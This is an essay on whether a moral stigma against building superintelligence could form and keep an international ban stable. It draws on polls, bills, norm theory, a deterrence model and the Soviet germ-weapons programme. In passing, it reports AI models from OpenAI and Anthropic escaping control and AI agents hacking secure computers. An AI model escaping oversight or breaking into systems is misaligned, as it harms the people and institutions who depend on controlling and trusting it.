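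It is hard to say how much of the money depends on reaching superintelligence. Anthropic's market value is roughly 19 to 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors are clearly paying for growth. The company more than doubled its sales in one quarter this year, and it might justify that price without superintelligence by selling coding tools to every large firm in the world. But the price might also collapse if a government capped what the models could do. Shareholders would presumably expect a collapse and oppose the cap.

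The cost would also depend on how much AI development the ban prohibited. Under the training limits that Scher and colleagues propose, companies could keep selling their current AI products but mostly could not develop the next ones. A ban that began just short of superintelligence would cost companies far less, but it would leave inspectors very little room for error.

Governments can sometimes separate things that differ only by degree, as they do with uranium. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bombs generally need about 90%, and the same centrifuges can make both. Governments keep the two apart through inspections and the threat of sanctions or worse, because an enrichment level doesn't horrify people much. Hatz describes studies that propose controlling advanced chips in a similar way, since they are physical objects that only a few companies can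 make. But one of these studies notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that anyone who steals a trained model can copy it.

Another study in her review draws on the treaty that removed American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. It argues that engineers should make permitted and forbidden AI easier to tell apart, so that inspectors have something to check. If they managed this, the substitute would be much more convincing. At present, superintelligence looks more like fossil fuels before wind and solar power became cheap than like chemical weapons, because many people can see the harm but also want what the industry causing it provides.

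### What an uncontrollable machine is worth to its owner

Supporters of the ban reply that superintelligence would endanger its makers along with everyone else. They argue that a machine nobody could control would be worth nothing to the company that built it, so a stigma would not have to outweigh any profit.

Dasdan largely agrees, though he is pessimistic about treaties. He argues that developers in a race will improve their systems faster than they can check them for safety, so the winner will probably release something it can't control. He adds that no company can be sure of winning, and that any lead may be short, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 when it matched leading models at much lower cost.

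He also admits that his argument works only if developers believe in the danger and act on it. As a rough illustration, suppose a government thinks that losing control of a superintelligence would be ten times as bad as owning a controllable one would be good. It should then build one only if it puts the chance of losing control below one in eleven, or about 9%. Two advisers who put that chance at 5% and 20% will give opposite advice, and neither can prove the other wrong without building a superintelligence.

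The problem is worse if the government expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway. Its own restraint would no longer remove the danger, so it may prefer to take the risk as the owner rather than as a bystander. Even a government that thought disaster quite likely could reason this way. It would stop only if it thought its rival would stop too, and either might still gain by cheating in secret.

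Investors have even less reason to act on the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned them its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". They still paid more than the company had expected to charge, though they may have believed the warning. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everybody can sensibly buy the shares, because they will pay off in the other 90% of cases and losing the money won't matter if everybody is dead.

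According to Miotti, Jacob Coxon, an engineer who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that those working on superintelligence think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. If they do, fear hasn't been enough to make them stop. They may think that somebody else would build it less carefully, or that they will learn to control it in time.

At Loos in September 1915, the wind blew some of the British army's chlorine back over its own trenches. The British kept working on better ways to deliver gas, and so did the other armies. An AI company that believed its next system would be uncontrollable would probably also treat this as a fault to fix. Anthropic's founders told investors that they started the company partly to avoid the dangers of AI. To convince such people that superintelligence wouldn't be profitable, campaigners would have to persuade them that they couldn't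 fix the fault in time.

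## Is a stigma against building superintelligence forming?

Most campaigns to stigmatize something look hopeless at first. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how the successful ones usually spread from country to country. Their account is one way to judge how far a stigma against building superintelligence has developed.

### Three stages of a norm

In the first stage, a few committed people try to persuade governments that something most people accept is wrong, as Jody Williams did with landmines. If they succeed, they reach a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink put very roughly at a third of the world's states, including some whose support is essential. In the second stage, other governments join quickly, many of them because staying out has become embarrassing. About 60 states supported a ban on landmines in May 1997, and about twice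 as many signed the treaty that December. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm because breaking it no longer occurs to them.

Each stage should leave different evidence. Advocacy produces campaigns, bills and a few people who make sacrifices for the cause. After a tipping point, governments with no strong views would sign up to a ban, and a company accused of building superintelligence would deny it, as Syria denied using gas. Once people had internalised the norm, nobody at an AI company would even suggest building superintelligence. Colin Powell showed roughly that attitude to nuclear weapons before the Gulf War.

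In December 2026, the stigma against superintelligence was in the first stage at best. No country appears to have outlawed building superintelligence, and President Trump, whose country matters most, has promised to encourage it.

Advocates may still be winning people over, but polls mostly measure fear and support for regulation, which are easy to mistake for the moral condemnation that stigma requires. A nervous passenger may want strict safety rules for airlines yet see nothing shameful in being a pilot.

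### Polls on AI and superintelligence

Most Americans are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in Politico's online poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Stricter wording lowers the number. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction when ABC News and the Washington Post asked in October. More than twice as many saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, which AI agents had already done by then.

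Support for regulation is even higher. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

Fewer people want to stop AI development than to slow it. Given four options, 47% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

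These questions were about AI in general, but someone who wants AI to continue may still want to rule out superintelligence. Five polls asked about that more directly. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports the oldest, and Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports the newest. The other three are in Hardin, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, and Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

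| Pollster and date | Sample | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, September 2023 | 1,118 Americans | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes | Vox |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | National US poll | Should developers wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable? | 64% yes | Hardin |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently? | 68% for, 25% against | Common Dreams |
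| Bryson Gillette, late September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed | Mousicos |
| Blue Rose Research, November 2026 | Just over 2,000 adults | Should superintelligent AI agents exist at all? | 45% wanted none | Teslo |

A majority sided with the campaigners in four of the five polls. Most respondents already did so in 2023, long before the Statement on Superintelligence or the break-in at Hugging Face. The polls' questions differ too much to show a trend, but nothing in the results suggests that opposition has surged.

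Some of the wording also makes support for a ban look stronger than it may be. Data for Progress asked about a pause and a ban together, so some respondents may have wanted only the pause. People who told the Future of Life Institute that developers should wait for scientific agreement may be happy for them to go ahead afterwards. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the institute's poll found only that 5% supported unregulated development. The other 95% presumably included people who would be satisfied with some regulation.

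None of the five polls measured whether people think building superintelligence is shameful. Blue Rose came closest, because it described the futures AI companies hope for rather than disasters, but 65% still rejected a world without work and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting AI that has gone right. This should encourage campaigners, because an objection to the goal would remain even if engineers solved the safety problem. But people can dislike a future without thinking badly of the people who build it.

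The argument that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't is the nearest equivalent to the imagined wars in the nuclear experiments. In the 2023 poll, most respondents rejected all five versions of it that they heard. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% thought safe development was more important for the United States than staying ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. These answers are firmer than those in the nuclear experiments, but respondents were not asked to imagine that China was a month from succeeding.

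The break-ins of summer 2026 and the warnings that followed seem to have changed public opinion of AI surprisingly little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the share of Americans who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, much the same as in March, before the break-ins.

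### From incidents to bills

The break-ins had more effect on politicians. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted it, and its founder, Miotti, calls it the first such bill in the world. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes the bill to the escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement, as Stan reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

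That is about one in twenty members of the two Houses, and the government declined to back the bill. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to go much further, because backbenchers' bills rarely become law and often serve mainly to put pressure on the government. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reports that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, had secured a debate for 19 November and would ask for limits on "runaway machine intelligence". Intentionally or not, the phrase avoids the word that Trump has adopted for ordinary AI.

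Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage British security by disabling or getting around the human authorities. The parliamentarians' letter also called it a security threat. This is a sensible way to approach a defence minister, but it presents superintelligence as dangerous without condemning the act of building it. A government that came to believe it could control superintelligence would have no reason left to ban it unless it also thought building it was disgraceful.

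Sobel also chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* proposes a different law, with light duties for low-risk AI and heavier ones for the rest. He apparently wants to regulate AI but prohibit superintelligence, and a workable stigma would need to make the same distinction.

American politicians have also become blunter. In mid-2025, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares complained that people in AI policy were too embarrassed to voice their real fears. He said members of Congress had praised his forthcoming book in private, but none would endorse it publicly. By September 2026, according to Miotti, Vice President Vance was telling companies "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". In late November, Common Dreams reports, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban,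 and Senator Sanders, who had already introduced a bill for one, urged "the new Democratic majority" to pass it.

The stigma on people who say that AI might kill everybody has weakened. Campaigners probably had to remove that stigma before they could create one against building superintelligence. They have made much less progress on the second task.

### Who calls it wrong?

Religious leaders are more used to calling things morally wrong than MPs are. At least one, Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical leader who signed the Statement, has called creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Walter Kim, another evangelical signatory, objected more mildly to racing to build them without "morally informed parameters", which leaves room for building them carefully. Hardin quotes both.

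Pope Leo XIV has made AI a major theme of his papacy, including in an encyclical, and he can reach far more people than Moore. But a call for AI to respect human dignity doesn't by itself condemn building superintelligence.

The clearest moral condemnation has come from inside the industry. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams reports that Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed with him and said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Giving up such a job is a sacrifice, the sort of evidence one would expect from a norm in its first stage.

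Others who share the fear have drawn different conclusions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but stayed. Jonathan Richard Schwarz left DeepMind and turned down other AI companies, mainly because he objected to how much power they were gathering. *Pacing the Frontier*, which employees signed, asks for less than a ban. A few resignations among many thousands of staff don't show that the profession is ashamed of its work.

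Shame may not reach AI developers who never meet the people angry at them. In an interview that Teslo describes, Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, predicted that AI would make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. "People should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI," he said. But he didn't expect the anger to trouble him, because "we live in a bubble. I won't meet those people." Cuba could disregard American condemnation because it cared what others thought, not Americans, and an engineer in San Francisco who cares mainly what peers think can likewise disregard a poll.

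### A name that companies are proud of

Meta calls its leading AI group Superintelligence Labs. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary promise of internal controls and outside audits. A few days later he put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". Trump uses the term loosely, so he isn't boasting about machines that nobody can control, but his government would not have named a task force after something it found disgusting.

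These names are strong evidence that the norm is nowhere near a tipping point, because past that point a company would deny wanting superintelligence. They are weaker evidence about the long run, since the US army's Chemical Warfare Service boasted about gas in the 1920s and chemical weapons are now taboo.

Even industry leaders who warn about superintelligence do not treat building it as shameful. In November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's laboratory, wrote that people might lose control of superintelligence and that the industry should stop assuming it was inevitable. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should force it to. Investors had meanwhile rushed to buy Anthropic's shares, and engineers continue to apply for the jobs that Coxon and Turner left.

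About two-thirds of Americans oppose building new data centres, and William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by opposing them. But much of this anger is about bills, water and noise rather than superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about 60% of voters want limits on new data centres and worry about their effects on water supplies and electricity prices. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are distinct forms of hostility to AI.

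The ABC News poll supports this, because opposition to data centres rises when people imagine one in their own community. Somebody who thought it disgraceful to build superintelligence would mind just as much if the company trained it a thousand miles away. A developer could satisfy many of the neighbours by paying for its own power station, and the training would continue. Still, opposition over cost can slow construction, and Lawrence at least connects the two complaints. He has called for a pause on both AI models and data centres.

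### Should campaigners shame the people who build it?

Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, thinks campaigners should condemn the people who create the risks as well as discussing the risks in the abstract. In his view, moral judgments are naturally about people. He thinks campaigners who predict extinction but stay friendly with AI engineers sound insincere, much like a mother who says her neighbour is endangering her children but still has him round for dinner.

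Miller expects stigma to work by depriving AI companies of staff, investors and services. Young engineers would be embarrassed to tell their parents where they worked, and they could easily take well-paid jobs in gaming or cybersecurity instead. Investors would sell, and law firms and landlords would look for other clients. Miller thinks this could slow AI more than regulation would, and that governments won't agree on strict laws until the public finds the work shameful. He argues that AI researchers would be especially vulnerable to stigma because they are used to admiration. He would forgive those who left and told the public what they had seen.

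Miller oversimplifies the history a little. He says that horror at gas in the First World War made it fairly easy to ban, but governments did not agree to give up their stockpiles until 1993. The weapons taboos also did not depend on making inventors into outcasts, since people came to condemn the use of these weapons while still honouring the men who had made them. Fritz Haber, who organised the chlorine attack at Ypres, received a Nobel Prize in chemistry soon after the war, although some foreign scientists protested. Americans treated Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, as a hero.

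He Jiankui's disgrace is closer to what Miller wants, but it let later gene-editing companies look responsible by comparison. If the public saw one reckless AI executive as the villain, his rivals might benefit in the same way.

Some people who share Miller's fears reply that shaming fails where no wider norm exists. A burglar knows that his neighbours disapprove of burglary, but an engineer at OpenAI may well have parents who are proud of her. If strangers call her evil, she will probably just think badly of them. These critics point out that people already disapprove of hiding a danger from the public, so executives who play down what they privately believe would be easier to shame than their junior staff.

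Miller's defenders answer that somebody has to enforce a norm before everyone accepts it, and the history of the slave trade supports them. In 1761 the Quakers in London decided to expel members who traded in slaves, 46 years before Parliament banned the trade. But they were shaming their own members, who wanted to stay. The nearest counterpart today is the community of people around San Francisco who worry about AI, many of whom have friends or housemates at AI companies. They are inside Lin's bubble, so their disapproval might hurt people at the companies in a way that a national poll doesn't. Miller complains that the community has been too friendly with these people to try shaming them.

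Another objection is that stigma drives out the wrong people, because the employees who would most hate to be thought reckless are probably the most careful ones. Turner's job at DeepMind was to work out how to stop AI from killing everyone, and somebody less worried may now be doing it. Miller would not regret such departures, because he thinks safety teams mainly make the companies look respectable. Whether the departures do harm depends on whether safety teams change what the companies build, and outsiders can't easily tell.

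Critics also point to pornography, which is disreputable but still makes a lot of money, and to cybercrime, which flourishes where governments tolerate it. Miller replies that a few people can make a pornographic film for a few thousand dollars, whereas advanced AI needs huge investment, rented computers and a large skilled staff, all of which stigma could cut off. This is a good answer as long as training remains expensive. It works less well for cybercrime, because a government that wanted superintelligence could supply the money and computers, and its engineers would work in secret.

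Shaming could also make the issue partisan, which it isn't quite at present. Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined the same forum on AI in September, and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders-Casar proposal in the Data for Progress poll. But about three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times. If Democrats did most of the shaming, Republicans might start to defend the companies out of party loyalty.

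Supporters of a ban disagree about what or whom to stigmatise. Tegmark wants to stigmatise the race. Sanders attacks the "greed of the Big Tech oligarchs", a personal criticism of owners rather than engineers. Others have protested outside the companies' offices and are willing to call the work evil, but not everyone who does it. They argue that a person can do something terrible without being terrible in general, and that calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually.

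Soares favors being blunt without being insulting. He would tell a senator plainly that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, then offer to work together on whatever they agree about. He thinks timid proposals do worse, because politicians who hear only about annual safety reports conclude that AI is an ordinary industry with ordinary lobbyists. As evidence, he says that five of the seven national security professionals he approached strongly praised his book. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since he chose whom to ask. He also considers it courageous for an AI developer to admit that nobody should be building superintelligence, even if the developer keeps building it.

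Miller would presumably call that hypocrisy, but the campaign depends on such admissions. Miotti cites warnings from the companies' chief executives, and Sanders told voters that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger. Hubinger is one of the most useful witnesses because he still works at Anthropic. If campaigners shunned him, he might stop talking to them, but if they thanked him, they would be telling younger engineers that his job is respectable.

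## Would stigma keep a ban stable if one violation could be enough?

Suppose every capable government has signed a ban on superintelligence and most people think building it would be disgraceful. Stigma could still influence a president who is considering building it in secret, even if nobody outside the government ever finds out.

A country caught violating the ban would lose standing as well as trade. The disgrace would also make trade sanctions easier to arrange. A government may not want to give up an export market because another country exceeded a limit on computation, but it will find sanctions harder to refuse if its own voters are appalled.

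Stigma would also make the project harder to run. Some engineers would turn the job down, and the president couldn't fully trust those who accepted it, since any of them might reveal the project to a foreign government.

Ideally, stigma would keep the president from ever weighing these risks. Officials who find an option shameful don't draft plans for it, and without plans a government would be slow to use it in a crisis, as governments would have been with gas in the Second World War.

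### A worked example

An agreement is stable if every party would rather comply than cheat as long as the others comply. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much stigma might help.

Let d be the chance that other countries discover a secret project in time to stop it, and G the value that the cheating government puts on having superintelligence. If the others catch it in time, it suffers material penalties P, such as sanctions, and a stigma S. It also bears other expected costs, K, whether or not they catch it. The government cheats if

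(1 − d)G > d(P + S) + K

The left side is the expected gain from cheating, and the right side is the expected loss. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once d reaches (G − K)/(G + P + S).

| Gain (G) | Penalties (P) | Other costs (K) | Stigma (S) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 15 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 60 | 15 | 30 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 60 | 15 | 60 | 0.39 |
| 150 | 60 | 15 | 60 | 0.50 |

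A stigma of 30 could represent a government that discounts the disgrace because it expects other countries to forget, as they largely did with India's nuclear tests. A stigma of 60 hurts as much as the sanctions do. At that level, inspectors with a 45% chance of finding a project in time would deter the government, but they would not without stigma. If the government comes to value superintelligence at 150 instead of 100, most of the benefit from stigma disappears.

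Stigma is a weak deterrent when detection is unlikely. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding the project, the stigma would have to reach 690 to deter a government that valued superintelligence at 100. If they had no chance of finding it, no amount of stigma would be enough.

This treats stigma as a loss of reputation, which a government suffers only if others find out about the project. Leaders who were themselves ashamed of the project would suffer even if it stayed secret, so their shame belongs in K. Moving the same 60 points from S to K cuts the chance of detection needed from 0.39 to 0.16, which is how much the dispute between Tannenwald and T. V. Paul matters in this example.

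The model also assumes that a government which succeeds faces no stigma. Patell and Guest (2026) give a reason to think this is roughly right. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is normally credible because a country that breaks it will have to deal with the same governments again. But a country with an overwhelming advantage might not need them any more, so the damage to its reputation could matter very little. They add that it would probably still matter somewhat, since even a dominant country may prefer admiration to tyranny, and that nobody knows whether AI can provide such an advantage.

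The model also assumes that a government neither gains nor loses by keeping to the ban, but a government that suspects a rival of cheating may see restraint as a large loss. It treats the choice as a single decision by one careful decision-maker, although governments change and ministries disagree. And it holds d, the chance of detection, fixed, although stigma could raise it by encouraging informers or lower it by making a project more secretive.

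### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids every party to develop, make or keep germ weapons, and its preamble calls their use "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". President Nixon had renounced American germ weapons in 1969, while under pressure at home and abroad over tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Britain's draft of the treaty included on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed them from the final text, Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, its leaders approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons programme.

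Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who later defected, put the staff at about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. More than half worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company. By 1990 the programme had tested thirteen germ agents and the means to deliver them. Its reserve factories could have started making thousands of tonnes within a year of an order.

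Yet the military value of germ weapons was evidently open to argument, since some Soviet officials thought them unnecessary for a country with so many nuclear weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the program's expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and wanted money for genetics. Ovchinnikov supposedly remarked that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Because there were no inspectors, a moderate gain was enough to make cheating worthwhile.

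The Soviet germ weapons programme had a higher secrecy classification than the nuclear one. Zilinskas attributes this to its illegality, but the Soviet Union was hiding its germ weapons long before the law forbade having them. In 1938 its defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that the country was "fully prepared" to answer germ warfare in kind. Other leaders, concerned about the country's reputation, thought this a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist countries had such weapons.

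Few people informed on the Soviet germ weapons programme out of shame. The first defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in 1989, about seventeen years after the programme's expansion began. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, and the KGB told scientists in briefings that the United States was still making germ weapons too. Equal rules are supposed to remove the excuse that the other side is also doing it, but without inspections the KGB could invent the other side's violation.

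After Nixon's announcement, US agencies used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American programme continued. Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest in their history that this may have reinforced Soviet suspicions, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg later told Congress that, judging from his interviews, the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to cheat.

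### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In 1979 workers at a military anthrax plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew spores over the people living and working downwind. The government blamed the resulting deaths on tainted meat. Soviet reports listed 66 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, but the true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

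American intelligence analysts soon suspected the truth but could not prove it. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, report that the CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, to look at the evidence. He was sceptical of the analysts' suspicions, and in 1988 he called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". His caution was reasonable, because the United States had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and the evidence had not supported that charge.

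Meselson could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. He published his conclusion in 1994, fifteen years after the leak. After the leak, the Soviet Union had moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan.

Pasechnik's defection revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. British and American leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times in 1990 and 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo documents show that he knew about it. The two governments kept their pressure private, probably because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters, so the Soviet Union suffered little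 public disgrace for the violation even after they discovered it.

President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories to British and American visitors, but the talks on how to do so collapsed, and under Vladimir Putin the government again claimed that the work had only ever been defensive. The Convention's weaknesses were still under discussion in November 2026, and Khotcholava (2026) argued in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that any new measures should also cover risks involving AI and agriculture.

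Stigma may have had some useful effect even here. A country can't frighten an enemy with a weapon it denies having, so secrecy deprived the Soviet Union of whatever deterrence its germ weapons could have provided. But secrecy also made cheating harder to detect, so stigma could backfire. In the model, if inspectors had a 55% chance of finding a project that carried no stigma, the government with a gain of 100 would not cheat. It would cheat if a stigma of 60 made it hide the project so well that the chance fell to 35%. Such a large fall seems unlikely, because anyone who breaks a treaty will want to hide it, with or without stigma.

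### When the first violation might be the last

The taboo on germ weapons survived the Soviet programme. Russia denies what the Soviet Union did, and no government openly claims the right to have such weapons. The taboo on chemical weapons has outlasted attacks at Ypres and in Ethiopia, Iraq and Syria. Both taboos survived because each violation did limited damage and there were still governments and a public left to object. In his RUSI article, Des Browne warns that humanity will not get a second opportunity to avoid "engineering our own extinction". If he is right, a ban on superintelligence would need near-perfect compliance.

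Perfect compliance is hard to achieve even when every party is very reliable. Suppose ten governments or companies could build superintelligence, and each has an independent 1% chance of violating the ban in any year. The chance of no violations in ten years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, and over thirty years the chance falls to about 5%.

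If stigma halved each party's yearly chance of cheating, the chance of ten years without a violation would rise from 37% to about 61%. Inspectors who stopped nine attempts in ten would alone raise the chance of ten years without a successful violation to about 90%. With both, it would be about 95%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the ten act independently. If the same crises tempted all of them, so that in any year either everyone cheated or nobody did, the chance of ten years without a violation would be about 90% even without inspectors. The real chance is probably somewhere between these two cases, because an arms race would tempt several governments at once, but a reckless leader could come to power in just one.

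The calculation also treats every violation as fatal, which is too pessimistic. Companies had trained dozens of models above the draft treaty's limit before anyone proposed it, and none of those models was a superintelligence. A cheat would probably have to break the rules several times to build one. If it needed five forbidden training runs, and inspectors had an independent 30% chance of noticing each, they would have an 83% chance of noticing at least one. The real chance would probably be lower, because a site that had escaped notice four times would be likely to escape it a fifth.

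Even if nobody would feel ashamed of breaking a strict limit on computation, the limit gives other countries time to discover a violation and respond before the violator has built anything uncontrollable. How much time depends on how quickly AI would improve beyond the limit, which nobody knows.

### Finding a secret data centre

Supporters of a ban can fairly reply that large AI projects are easier to see than germ weapons. A seed culture of anthrax fits in a vial the size of a thumbnail, while 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts of power, according to Scher and colleagues' *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Satellites can detect the heat from such a site, and somebody has to supply its transformers and cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know about most large data centres.

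Smaller sites are harder to find. An H100 can do roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so a thousand of them could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about a month while drawing little more than one megawatt. Large sites may also become easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate more than 100 megawatts, so a government could power a secret site without using the public grid. It also estimates that the amount of computation chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, work that now takes 130 megawatts would take about 12 megawatts, and the world already has roughly 500 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts.

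*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites, which makes it less useful to search for a single large site. It suggests that tracking chips from the factory onwards and encouraging whistleblowers could still work. Stigma would help encourage whistleblowers, at least in countries where engineers can talk to journalists without being imprisoned. The Soviet record is a reason not to count on whistleblowers in other countries.

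In the July 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues say that the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

### A violator who is afraid too

Fear that superintelligence would kill even its makers might also deter a violator. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even North Korea, which defied the world to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders don't want to die.

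In the model, this fear is part of K. Once K is as large as G, a government won't cheat even if it is certain it won't be caught. So fear could protect a ban against secret projects, even though concern for reputation can't.

The ban has to restrain even the government that is least afraid of superintelligence. Suppose ten governments honestly estimate the danger, and their average estimate is correct. Some will still underestimate it, and the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to build. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It gets worse as more governments and companies become able to build superintelligence.

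Yudkowsky and Soares rely on verification as well as fear, and they cite the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties as precedents for checking compliance. The biological treaty is a poor precedent because it has no inspectors. They also credit humanity with "a pretty good job" of managing nuclear proliferation. That is fair for nuclear weapons, which spread to a few more countries without causing a nuclear war, but by their own account, a single such failure with superintelligence would kill everybody.

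### What verification has to supply

Stigma can make people angry about a violation only after they know about it, so verification has to find the violation early enough for their anger to make a difference. Finding out after seventeen years was soon enough in the case of germ weapons, because nobody used them, but a secret AI project might need only months to build superintelligence.

Verification also has to produce evidence that a sceptic in another country will accept. American intelligence was right about Sverdlovsk and wrong about yellow rain, but outsiders had no good way to know which accusation was true. Inspectors with access to the Sverdlovsk plant could have settled that case while the plant was still making anthrax.

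Governments that obey the ban also need inspections, so that they can prove they are obeying it. In August 1972 Soviet officials visited an American germ-weapons site that was about to become a cancer laboratory, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. A more thorough visit might not have convinced his government, but it would have made the KGB's story harder to maintain.

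Good evidence of a violation isn't enough to stop it. After Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments knew about the Soviet programme for more than two years, and the work continued. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members of the draft treaty need only "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against countries outside it. Somebody would have to decide in advance what those measures were and who would carry them out.
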